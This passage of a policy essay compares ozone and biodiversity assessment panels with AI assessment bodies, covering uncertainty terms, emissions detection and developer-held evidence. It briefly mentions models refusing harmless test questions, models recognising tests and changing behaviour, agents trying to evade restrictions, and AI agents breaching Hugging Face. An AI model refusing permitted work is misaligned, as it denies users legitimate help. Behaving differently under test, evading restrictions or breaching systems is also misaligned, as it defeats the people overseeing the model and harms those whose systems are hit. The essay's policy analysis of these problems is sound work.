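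A dissent from an author is informative because the author has seen the same evidence as the majority and remains unconvinced. The rule should also help the majority, who need not weaken a finding until every member can accept it. But "appropriately" could mean a page of argument or half a sentence, and the terms do not require dissenters to sign their views. A member whose employer sells an old chemical could also use a dissent to make a settled question look open, which is one reason the conflict-of-interest rules matter. An AI panel could reduce this risk by naming dissenters and requiring them to cite evidence.

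### Methyl bromide

The hardest test of TEAP's approach involved methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers pumped into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. A use qualified only if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market.

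Governments nominated uses of methyl bromide, and TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviewed each nomination. The committee could recommend the amount requested, recommend less or nothing, or report that it was unable to assess the nomination. Like "inconclusive" at IPBES, "unable to assess" meant that data were lacking, not that farmers could manage without the gas. The committee's recommendations did not bind the parties.

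For 2005, the United States asked for about 39% of the methyl bromide it had used in 1991, the baseline year. The treaty had limited developed countries to 30% in 2003 and 2004, so the request would have allowed American farmers more after the phase-out date than just before it. At a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004, the parties granted the United States about 35%. They capped new production and imports at 30%, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

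Part of the disagreement was about evidence. A substitute that works in one soil or climate may fail in another, so trials can conflict without any of them being wrong, and a committee can resolve this by stating where each result applies. But deciding whether a substitute is "economically feasible" also requires a judgement about what losses are acceptable. If a substitute kills the pests but costs a strawberry grower a tenth of her income, an expert on soil pests can estimate the loss but has no special authority to decide whether she should bear it. The parties had included that judgement in the definition of a critical use, which they then asked a technical committee to apply.

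Recording a minority view works well for a dispute about whether a chemical kills a certain worm, but much less well for one about how much money growers should lose to protect the ozone layer. Field trials could not have settled the second dispute, and the parties resolved it by bargaining. They agreed on a cap of 30%, which matched the limit already in force.

The case also brought the committee under scrutiny. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions includes a review of the committee's working procedures at the same special meeting, another at the regular meeting later that year, and a decision to give it financial assistance. The list shows no such review of any other single committee. An AI panel could face the same scrutiny if governments asked it whether a safeguard was "feasible" instead of how many attacks the safeguard stops and what it costs.

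### What the AI assessments do

In the 2026 AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty in ordinary sentences rather than with a fixed set of confidence terms. They often specify the kind of uncertainty. They write that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remain limited. On employment, they report that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those lost.

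Their wording is less helpful about the future. They call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. If they had used the IPBES probability scale, they would have had to decide whether any of these outcomes was likely. They may have had no good basis for deciding, but readers cannot tell whether the three outcomes are about equally probable or one is a remote possibility. The 2026 edition draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to be more specific.

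The earlier editions show how much it helps to explain why experts disagree. The first full edition, published by the UK government, reported that some experts think the worst risks are decades away and others expect severe dangers within a few years. A minister learns from this that experts disagree, but not why. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had explained that experts often differed because they had different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. Researchers can study the speed of progress and test the measures, but what society will do depends largely on the minister and her colleagues.

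In the same interim report, Bengio wrote that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research was, given its methods. Confidence terms would be a simple way to do this. They would take time to apply, and authors would have to revise them often, but the AI Safety Report already comes out about once a year.

The interim report also has a page headed "Differing views", which only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used. He objected to the report's negative tone. He accepted that the text described the future as open, but thought the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might lessen the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked that later editions cover AI's effects on education, public information and democracy, as well as assessments of its impact on human rights. He considered the lack of these assessments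 a significant omission.

The complaint about tone concerns how readers will react, and the request concerns scope. Neither disputes a finding, so a confidence term could not have captured them, and a signed note was the right tool. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Seoighe saw himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so he may also have been speaking for them. The page would have been more useful with a reply from the Chair and an example of a sentence Seoighe found too bleak.

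Other contributors may have disagreed without being named. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but the page does not link those disagreements to people or passages. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no "Differing views" section, and the edition's narrower scope took it further from what Seoighe had requested.

The UN panel has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. In the preliminary report that the United Nations published in July 2026, the panel's 40 members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". No member has to endorse every point. This protects members, but readers cannot tell whether the doubts concern a detail about crop yields or the warning about losing control of AI.

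The panel's treatment of jobs shows why listing conflicting studies side by side is not enough. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, and the panel does not mention a matching group in Denmark. Age or method could explain the gap as well as institutions could. In IPBES terms, the effect of AI on employment looks unresolved, and the institutional explanation is closer to inconclusive.

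### Grading an AI finding

A test published in November 2026 shows how the IPBES terms could work for AI. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model tried every question six times.

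The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on 16 tries, four for each version of the question. By this measure the five models averaged 86%. In IPBES style, the finding might read:

*Leading AI models can answer almost all easy questions, but they do not do so consistently (established but incomplete). On one test, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries at four versions of a question. Across all 18 models tested, about three quarters of wrong answers came from misreading images.*

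The finding does not qualify as "well established", even though the test produced 58,752 answers. A large study is still one study, and Kelly and colleagues know of no other that measures both kinds of consistency together on basic tasks with text and images. Related claims need ratings of their own:

| Claim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models have more trouble with images than with text | Established but incomplete | Kelly and colleagues found this in all of the top nine models, and Bengio and colleagues also report trouble with counting objects in images |
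| Models are about as unreliable in everyday work as on this test | Inconclusive | The test used single questions without tools, and its designers kept questions that earlier models had got wrong |
| Models are too unreliable for a particular job | None | The answer depends on what an error costs and who pays for it |

Reporting only one score from the test would mislead some readers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try, 92.4% when it had to be right every time, and 100% when one success in 16 tries was enough. Its developer could truthfully advertise the 100%, while a critic could truthfully quote the 86% average for the top five models.

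Small differences between models grow quickly when they have to be consistent, which the single-try score of about 97% doesn't show. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on consistency. Part of that gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures because the questions were harmless. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

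The 86% score can't be read as a 14% error rate, because one wrong answer in six tries at one version is enough to cut the score for that family to a third. The errors also cluster on certain questions, some of which a model gets wrong on every try. This clustering makes the scores higher than they would be if every try had an independent 97% chance of success, in which case a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. Users can learn to avoid a task that always fails, but random failures are harder to plan for. Averaged across the 18 models, each type of failure accounts for about half of the shortfall.

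The average also combines scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, with margins of error of roughly four to six points, so the test cannot reliably separate the models in second and third place. It includes both text-only questions and questions with images. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency on families of text-only questions, but between 64% and 89% on families with images.

A headline saying that AI fails at tasks humans find easy would also be wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the top models' scores on a single try, although the models' scores also include the variants. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

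All nine authors work for Google, whose models took third and fifth place, and a Google model graded the answers. An assessment should mention this, but also that Kelly and colleagues checked the grading with a competitor's model, which judged only 3% of the answers marked wrong to be possibly correct or defensible. A hospital reading scans and a shop sorting product photos could accept all these figures and still make opposite decisions about using the same model.

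## Evidence held by companies and states

Confidence terms describe the strength of the evidence that authors have seen. If a company or government shows them only its good results, even careful authors may give a false finding a high confidence rating. Whether they can discover the mistake depends on who else can examine the evidence.

Anyone can examine public evidence, such as a published paper or an AI model that people can download. A government that doubts a finding based on it can ask its own scientists to repeat the work. Evidence shown to assessors in confidence is harder to accept. If a developer lets a panel read its test results on the condition that the panel publishes only a summary, readers have to trust the panel. Sometimes only the owner has seen the evidence, as with a company's tests of a model it uses only internally. An assessment can then only repeat the owner's account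 and say where it came from.

### How air samples exposed a banned gas

The parties to the Montreal Protocol report their own production of controlled chemicals. If a government doesn't know about a factory, or chooses not to mention it, the factory's output is missing from the figures. This probably happened with CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had agreed to end production by 2010 and had reported close to none since 2006.

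In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) compared those reports with air measurements from remote sites. Atmospheric CFC-11 was still falling, but after 2012 only about half as fast as in the previous decade. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. From the global measurements, the team estimated that annual emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to about 67,000 tonnes.

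The team then considered more innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam releases CFC-11 when builders demolish the walls around it, but the rate of release would have had to double in 15 years to explain the increase. These emissions should also have risen first in developed countries, and American emissions were falling. Factories can make some CFC-11 by accident, though probably not enough. The most likely explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

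A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jump when polluted air passes over, and computer models of how winds carry gases to work out where the emissions came from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. This was 40% to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

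Nobody located the rest, and the measurements could not show which industry was responsible. But the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had begun to act before Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. In *Decision XXX/3*, in 2018, the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to report on the emissions and TEAP to report on their possible sources. They also asked every party with relevant information to submit it by 1 March 2019. In *Decision XXXI/3*, later in 2019, they asked any party that discovered it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". Neither decision mentions China. Scientists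 could publish where the gas came from while governments wrote requests that applied to every party, and China probably found such general requests easier to accept.

China inspected its industry, closed some illegal plants and announced stricter enforcement. Its inspectors found far too little illegal production to account for the increase in CFC-11 emissions. By 2019, however, eastern China's emissions were down to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the 7,200 tonnes a year before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000, close to their earlier level. Without the air measurements, other governments could not have known whether the inspections had dealt with the real problem.

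*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) is the Scientific Assessment Panel's final account. Montzka, Rigby and Park were among the 11 people who wrote it. They knew the evidence best, but they were also assessing their own discoveries. This matters less because others were also able to measure the gas.

### HFC-23, where the gap remains

The same method has revealed a larger discrepancy that the parties have not resolved. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the chemical HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to gases of this kind, requires countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable".

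For about 20 years, measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed well with those implied by countries' reports. During that period, a UN climate scheme verified the destruction of large amounts of the gas, mostly in China. The figures diverged from 2015, when a few developing countries began to report destroying or reusing much more of the gas but global emissions did not fall. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, put the gap for 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. Their regional comparisons, rounded here, show that the emissions implied by reports can be too high or too low.

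| Area | Emissions measured from the air, 2023 (tonnes) | Emissions according to countries' reports (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 14,200 | About 2,000 |
| Eastern China | 5,600 | 900, for all of China |
| North-western Europe | 150 | About 20, for 2022 |
| Australia | 25 | About 55 |

Eastern China accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap. The countries with regional estimates generate 93% of the HFC-23 that governments report, but the estimates add up to only 43% of global emissions. The estimates cover some of these countries only partly, and there are no recent ones for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. The missing gas could come from any of these places or from an unidentified source. Factories may also be destroying less of the gas than governments report. TEAP has searched for overlooked industrial sources, but all the known ones together account for at most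 3,700 tonnes.

At the parties' 2025 meeting, HFC-23 took up more time in the small negotiating groups than any other subject, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. In *Decision XXXVII/2*, the parties asked both panels for an update in 2026, with further analysis of the discrepancy and a description of any gaps in the data. They also invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain how they estimate their emissions, but only "on a voluntary basis". The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2026) published its response that September. According to Cooling Post, EIA has complained that industry confidentiality leaves TEAP short of data.

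The parties discussed the update in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share emissions data derived from observations and asked the science panel for more analysis. They could not agree on new monitoring stations, partly because of disputes over arrangements for potential host countries. Existing measurements show that the reports are badly wrong, but locating the errors will take further measurements, which governments still have to allow.

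### Why outsiders could check

Both discoveries were possible because gases leave the factory and cross borders. Anyone with suitable instruments can sample the atmosphere without entering a plant or asking its owner. A Chinese official who distrusted an American laboratory's figures could look at South Korean or Japanese data, or ask Chinese scientists to take their own samples.

Outsiders need instruments in the right places and other information to interpret the readings. The stations that located the CFC-11 were downwind of eastern China, and The Conversation (2019) pointed out gaps in the network elsewhere. Scientists also needed decades of earlier measurements, knowledge of how quickly each gas breaks down, and official figures to compare with their results. Even then, the increase in CFC-11 that began after 2012 did not appear in the scientific literature until 2018.

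The ozone panels assessed the results of scientists who had been measuring the air for years, using a network the panels did not build. An AI panel that does no research of its own would likewise depend on independent testers, and choosing better authors could not make up for a lack of them.

### Unpublished evidence at IPBES

Much of what people know about biodiversity has never appeared in a journal. A fishing community may notice a species disappearing long before a biologist counts it. Under IPBES's rules for its reports, authors rely mainly on public, peer-reviewed literature, but they may also use unpublished material and Indigenous and local knowledge. They must fully justify including it, label unpublished material as such, and make it available to reviewers.

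Under the rules, anyone who submits unpublished material for a first draft should supply a copy, and the secretariat should give reviewers any hard-to-find source they request. An assessment's co-chairs identify where the material came from and make sure it has suitable safeguards. For example, a community might want to describe the decline of a medicinal plant without revealing where it still grows.

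Reviewers receive the drafts in confidence, so an owner can show them a source without publishing it. If the owner refuses to show it to any reviewer, the assessment cannot use it as evidence. This rule is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer who reads an account of a forest can judge only whether it supports the claim in the draft. To check whether the account is true, someone would have to visit the forest or find a second source.

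An AI assessment could accept a developer's unpublished safety tests on the same terms. The difficulty would be the number of reviewers. IPBES wants as many expert reviewers as possible, from all countries, while a developer would probably prefer a few, bound by confidentiality agreements. If none of them came from a rival country, that country's government would have little more reason to believe the test results than it had before the review.

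### What outsiders can see of frontier AI

The most important evidence about frontier models often stays with their developers. In its July 2026 report, the UN AI Panel says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk levels, but they set those levels themselves and no outsider verifies them.

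The panel's own sources are mostly public. They include published research, employment data, and test scores collected by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Its estimate of how computing power is divided between countries covers only the largest publicly known clusters, so it would miss a secret one.

The 2026 AI Safety Report depends on similar material, including research papers, public competitions and documents in which developers describe their own models. For instance, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Readers learn the companies' conclusions but not the full test results. An IPBES-style label, such as "developer's own test, full results not seen by the authors", would make this clear.

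Neither body can require a company to hand over records or open a model for inspection, and company staff who join as authors may have a duty of confidentiality to their employers. Outsiders cannot tell how many tests a company ran without publishing the results, although developers do publish unwelcome results and nothing suggests that they routinely invent good ones.

How much an outsider can check depends on how the developer has released the model.

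| Model | What outsiders can test | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Its answers, its internal workings, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards | Usually the training data, and any failures during development |
| Closed, but available to customers | Its answers, within the limits the developer sets | Its internal workings, and how often its safeguards fail for other users |
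| Used only inside the company | Nothing without the company's permission | Whether it exists, what it can do, and how it behaves |

Open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to an atmospheric gas, because American and Chinese scientists can download the same file, run the same questions and compare their answers. But the UN panel warns that models, unlike a gas, may recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Researchers are developing ways to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if its developer gives them access to that activity.

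Publishing an independent test can also make it useless, because a model may memorise the answers during training. Testers therefore increasingly keep their questions private, which means a rival government cannot fully check the questions either. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of questions and letting experts from several countries inspect the rest under supervision.

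Accidents provide some evidence outside developers' control. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face had its own systems to examine. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, which can include events a developer would rather not discuss. However, they contain only what someone noticed and reported, and a failure inside a laboratory may affect nobody outside it.

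### Testing by government institutes

A government institute can test closed models more thoroughly than most academics can, if the developer agrees. Its staff can handle results that would be dangerous to publish, such as a model's advice on making a pathogen, and give an assessment panel a summary of them. The UK's AI Security Institute does this kind of testing. But the UN panel calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic", and most countries lack the expertise to examine the most capable models.

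Such an institute has no right to enter a rival's laboratories. It can test a rival company's closed models only as a customer would, and it may learn nothing about models that the company has not released. It can do much more with open-weight models. This difference would currently expose Chinese developers to closer examination than several leading American ones, which keep their best models closed. China could reasonably object to an assessment that found more faults in Chinese models simply because outsiders could inspect them.

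Two rival institutes could start by separately testing the same open-weight model. If their results differed, they could compare methods until they found the reason. Each could then use the agreed method on its own country's closed models and give the results to the panel. This would make the figures comparable, but neither side could be sure that the other had tested its strongest model or reported every result.

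### Intermediaries that pool company data

Developers may be more willing to share data if competitors cannot see which figures are theirs. A trusted organisation could collect the number of serious incidents at each company, or the share of attacks that got past its safeguards, and give assessors only the combined figures. The UN panel suggests that developers could share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their models, but notes that there is no common standard for doing so while protecting privacy. Companies would also need to agree on definitions, because a total means very little if one company counts every attempt by an agent to evade a restriction and another counts only attempts that caused damage.

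Pooling hides each company's figures less well when few companies take part. With three companies, any two could combine their figures and subtract them from the total to learn the third's. The intermediary might have to publish ranges, or wait until it had data from more companies.

The Ozone Secretariat collects countries' reports in a somewhat similar way. Montzka and Burkholder's team could publish HCFC-22 production totals for developing and developed countries up to 2023, but separate public figures for China ended in 2018. Such totals help in following a trend but do not show whether each contributor reported honestly. In the HFC-23 case, for example, reported emissions added up to about a seventh of what scientists measured in the air.

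An intermediary could check a rival's figures for consistency, but would need to inspect the records behind them to tell whether they were true. American and Chinese companies might accept auditors from a neutral country for a narrow question, such as whether a company had counted all its logged incidents. Their governments would also have to agree, and both might fear that an auditor would pass on technical secrets.

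### Legal duties to disclose

A law can penalise companies for hiding evidence that they could otherwise choose to withhold. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents. The duty applies to systems on the EU market, so American and Chinese companies that sell there will have to follow the same rule. This makes it more useful than a law covering only domestic companies for an assessment whose readers include rival powers.

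A reporting duty tied to the European market would not normally cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California or Beijing, which leaves a large gap. Reports also go to regulators, who may have to keep them confidential. To help an assessment, the law would have to let regulators share the evidence with the panel, perhaps without company names, and let a few of the panel's reviewers see the original reports.

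Reporting requirements are also hard to enforce. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to report their production, yet new CFC-11 production went unreported. A regulator with inspection powers could compare a company's incident reports with its internal logs, but outside its own jurisdiction it would need the consent of the government there.

Governments may hold the evidence that is hardest to obtain. They may classify the results of their own tests on cyberattacks or weapons, and they can order a company, on national security grounds, not to disclose its results. A domestic disclosure law is unlikely to override such an order, and a rival state cannot enforce its own disclosure law abroad. An assessment panel can still ask each government whether it holds relevant test results and publish the reply, including a refusal. The panel should not treat a lack of public evidence about a danger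 as evidence that the danger is small.

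## How often to report, and how fast

Evidence about AI can go out of date within months, even when every government can check it. The speed of an assessment body has three parts, which are easy to confuse. Frequency is how often it publishes a report, delay is how old the evidence is when the report comes out, and responsiveness is how soon it answers a new question.

A panel can answer a request quickly and still rely on old data. The ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel took about a year to answer a request about HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose measured emissions far exceed what countries report. That was quick for a panel that publishes a full assessment every four years, but the latest emissions figures it gave the parties in 2025 were for 2023.

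### Several schedules at once on ozone

The full ozone assessments come out slowly. The parties agreed on the questions for the current round in 2023. The reports are due by the end of 2026, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's schedule for TEAP puts the synthesis of all three panels' work in 2027, so an official who reads only the synthesis will wait about four years for answers.

TEAP also writes a progress report every year. Under two standing requests from the parties, the report must cover technical progress in replacing controlled chemicals and any important new developments. The schedule has 23 entries for 2026, most of which feed into the progress report or the full assessment. A few apply only in certain cases, such as when a country nominates a new critical use of methyl bromide.

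The reporting interval depends on the subject. The parties get news of less harmful propellants for medical inhalers every year, but a review of alternatives to HFCs, the gases that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, only every five years. TEAP normally reports on laboratory uses of ozone-depleting substances every four years, but it must include any "new compelling information" in that year's progress report. Similarly, an AI assessment could review AI's effects on employment once a year, or sooner if a major study appeared, and review what AI agents can do every few months.

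For a single question, TEAP can appoint a temporary body. Its terms of reference, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, set out how this works:

1. The parties make a specific request.
2. TEAP appoints experts, after consulting the office in each expert's country that handles treaty business.
3. The group writes a report, which must explain how TEAP chose the members.
4. TEAP reviews the report and forwards it to the parties.
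5. The group normally disbands within a year. It can continue for longer only if the parties confirm it by a decision.

If the question turns out to be large and lasting, TEAP should ask the parties for a new permanent committee instead. In 2026 a task force worked out how much money the treaty's fund for developing countries would need for 2027–2029, in time for the parties to decide the amount at their yearly meeting. The schedule also provided for a supplement to the task force's report.

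The one-year limit gives governments a date to plan around and prevents temporary groups from becoming permanent by default. But the parties take formal decisions only once a year, so a question that arises just after one meeting could wait nearly a year before the parties request an answer, and up to another year to receive it. The ozone panels can partly avoid this delay by raising new issues themselves.

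### Two routes at IPBES

A standard IPBES assessment takes about four years. The IPBES procedures provide a fast track for assessments of a single theme or method, but not for regional or global ones. The global assessment therefore has to follow the slower standard process, even though it most needs to be current.

| Step | Standard route | Fast track | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Plenary approves a full scoping | Plenary approves the assessment itself, after an initial scoping by a small team | Decide |
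| Detailed plan | Experts hold a scoping workshop; the Plenary reviews the result, or members comment for four weeks | No separate step | Decide or comment (standard route only) |
| Authors | Nominations, then selection by the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | The same | Supply most of the names |
| First draft | Experts review the chapters for at least six weeks | Experts and governments review the chapters and summary for at least eight weeks, or six by special decision | Comment (fast track only) |
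| Second draft | Experts and governments review the chapters and a first draft of the summary for at least eight weeks | No separate step | Comment (standard route only) |
| Final draft | Translation of the summary into six languages, then a last government review with no minimum length | The same | Comment |
| Clearance | Plenary accepts the chapters and approves the summary | The same | Decide |

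The compulsory reviews of the drafts take at least 14 weeks on the standard route and at least six on the fast track, a saving of only eight weeks. The rest of the saving has to come from leaving out the full scoping and the second draft, and from authors working faster.

### The first fast-track assessment

The assessment of business and biodiversity was the first to use the fast track. IISD reports that IPBES developed the assessment in a little more than two years. Governments approved it in February 2026 after a week of disputes over the summary.

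Governments approved the scope in July 2022, about three years and seven months before they approved the summary. The idea dates from a 2018 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, so more than seven years passed between the idea and the assessment. The fast track shortened only part of that time.

Some participants in Manchester worried that the timetable had strained the experts and left governments too little opportunity to comment. The number of comments supports the concern about strain. Reviewers sent over 6,000, and the IPBES rules require authors to record a response to each one. If the authors had six months, they had to handle more than 230 comments a week, and most were volunteers with other jobs. Other participants thought the fast track could help IPBES keep up with a quickly changing field.

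Governments then gave themselves an additional review of the next two assessments, on monitoring biodiversity and on spatial planning. Both are fast-track assessments, so the extra review restores much of what the fast track had cut. But it may not delay them, because they have to wait for the Plenary anyway. The authors expected to finish the monitoring assessment in 2026, and the Plenary does not meet again until the second half of 2027. No country had offered to host that meeting when members set the date.

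The Plenary commissioned the monitoring assessment in September 2023. If governments approve it at the next session, it will have taken about four years, as long as a standard assessment, and at least six months will have passed since the authors finished, leaving its evidence less current. Members have asked for a review of how the fast track has worked. That review should cover the Plenary's calendar as well as the authors' schedule.

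### The shortest time the rules allow

The fast-track rules set no minimum time for choosing authors, drafting, or the final government review. The only period they specify is the six-week review, and even that is an example of what the Bureau and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel may allow. A determined team might take ten weeks to find authors, 16 to write, six for the review, eight to revise, and eight for translation and governments' last comments. That makes 48 weeks, or about 11 months. All but the six weeks are guesses, though not wildly optimistic ones for a short report on a narrow question.

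The Plenary has to approve both the start and the end of an assessment, so the shortest possible time is the interval between two sessions. Finishing in 11 months would therefore not help much. Measured from the end of one session to the end of the next, the last three intervals were roughly 14, 15 and 14 months, and the current one will be at least 16. If members had commissioned a fast-track assessment in Manchester, they could not have approved it before July 2027.

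Pollution was the clear favourite among four possible topics, but members did not commission an assessment and asked only for a proposal to consider at the next session. If they choose a fast-track assessment then, they could approve it no earlier than the session planned for the second half of 2028. That would be at least 28 months after the topic became the favourite, and it would leave the authors only about a year. AI tools may help authors search the literature faster, but they do not make the Plenary meet sooner.

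Governments could remove some of the delay without giving up their vote. In June 2021 the Plenary met online and approved the scope of two assessments, so members can start work without meeting in person. Agreeing on a summary line by line would be harder online, especially for delegations with poor connections or inconvenient time zones.

### The two AI bodies

The AI Safety Report has come out about once a year, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Its team published two "key updates" in between because some findings needed revising sooner. For instance, according to the Australian Department of Industry's summary of the second update, 12 companies published safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but outsiders can hardly verify whether companies follow them. A count like this goes out of date within a few months.

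However, the updates were badly spaced. The first came more than eight months after the full edition, and the second followed six weeks later, only ten weeks before the next full edition. No update seems to have appeared in the ten months since. The team can publish whenever it likes, but no rule requires it to, so readers cannot tell whether the lack of an update means that the findings still hold.

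The UN AI Panel has firmer deadlines because it must present a report at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its next report is due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. That is about ten months after the panel's preliminary report.

It had much less time for that first report. Members first met on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations, and published on 1 July, 17 weeks later. The co-chairs described the process in *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (UN Transcripts, 2026), a machine-made record. Members ranked their preferred subjects and formed seven working groups. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a meeting in Madrid in April, a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group met weekly to take urgent decisions.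 Most members had two or three meetings a week.

The panel gave up three things to meet the deadline, most obviously completeness. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel knew from the start that it could not be comprehensive.

It also postponed wider consultation with outside experts. In June, Bengio described a mechanism for this only as a possibility. The panel had 40 members for seven subjects, an average of fewer than six per subject, so it cannot have had a specialist on everything. An outside labour economist might have questioned its comparison of American and Danish jobs, for example. Authors learn from comments what they have missed, though IPBES authors may have resented some of the 6,000 they received.

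The third sacrifice is harder to see in the text. Ressa told governments that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She was describing the effect of consensus rather than haste, but she also said that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and a panel with 17 weeks has little time for either. A government that reads the report as the panel's full view will therefore underestimate how worried some members are.

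The panel kept the delay short for some of its evidence. The newest source in the preliminary report that the United Nations published is a news article from 1 June, one month before publication, but the report's figure for how many teachers use AI is from 2024. A single publication date can hide how much the findings differ in age, so each important finding should carry its own date.

The thematic briefs have made the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI more responsive. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, less than four months after the breach, which happened that summer. To have the brief ready for world leaders meeting in New York that week, the panel issued an "advance unedited version". The announcement also seems rushed, since one member's quotation contains the same sentence twice. Clumsy prose seems acceptable for the sake of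 speed, provided that somebody has still checked the findings.

The panel has also published a brief on what countries need in order to benefit from AI, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice dated 20 November on the UN Innovation Network's site. That subject changes more slowly than the behaviour of AI agents, so the panel could have left it for the annual report. But many governments care about it more than they care about a breach at an American company. If the panel had responded quickly only to dangers from the most advanced AI, it would have suggested that these governments' questions could wait.

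### How fast a finding about AI ages

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%.

Suppose a yearly assessment had gone to press in April 2026. It could have correctly reported that the best models failed almost completely at a kind of reasoning that people find manageable. A minister would then have had to rely on that finding until the April 2027 edition, even if a new model did far better within weeks.

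A hurried update could also mislead the minister, because a score depends partly on how the testers run the test. An update would have to be quick and still explain the conditions behind any new score. Someone who understands the test could write that explanation in a paragraph, without delaying the update by another year.

Scores on some older tests have risen quickly. The UN panel reports that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. If a two-year assessment had begun in January 2025, its first figures would have been that far out of date before it was finished. The panel also cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

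The doubling time gives a rough idea of how much a delay matters. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Age of the evidence | Growth if length doubles every seven months | Growth if length doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |
| Four years | 116 times | About 4,100 times |

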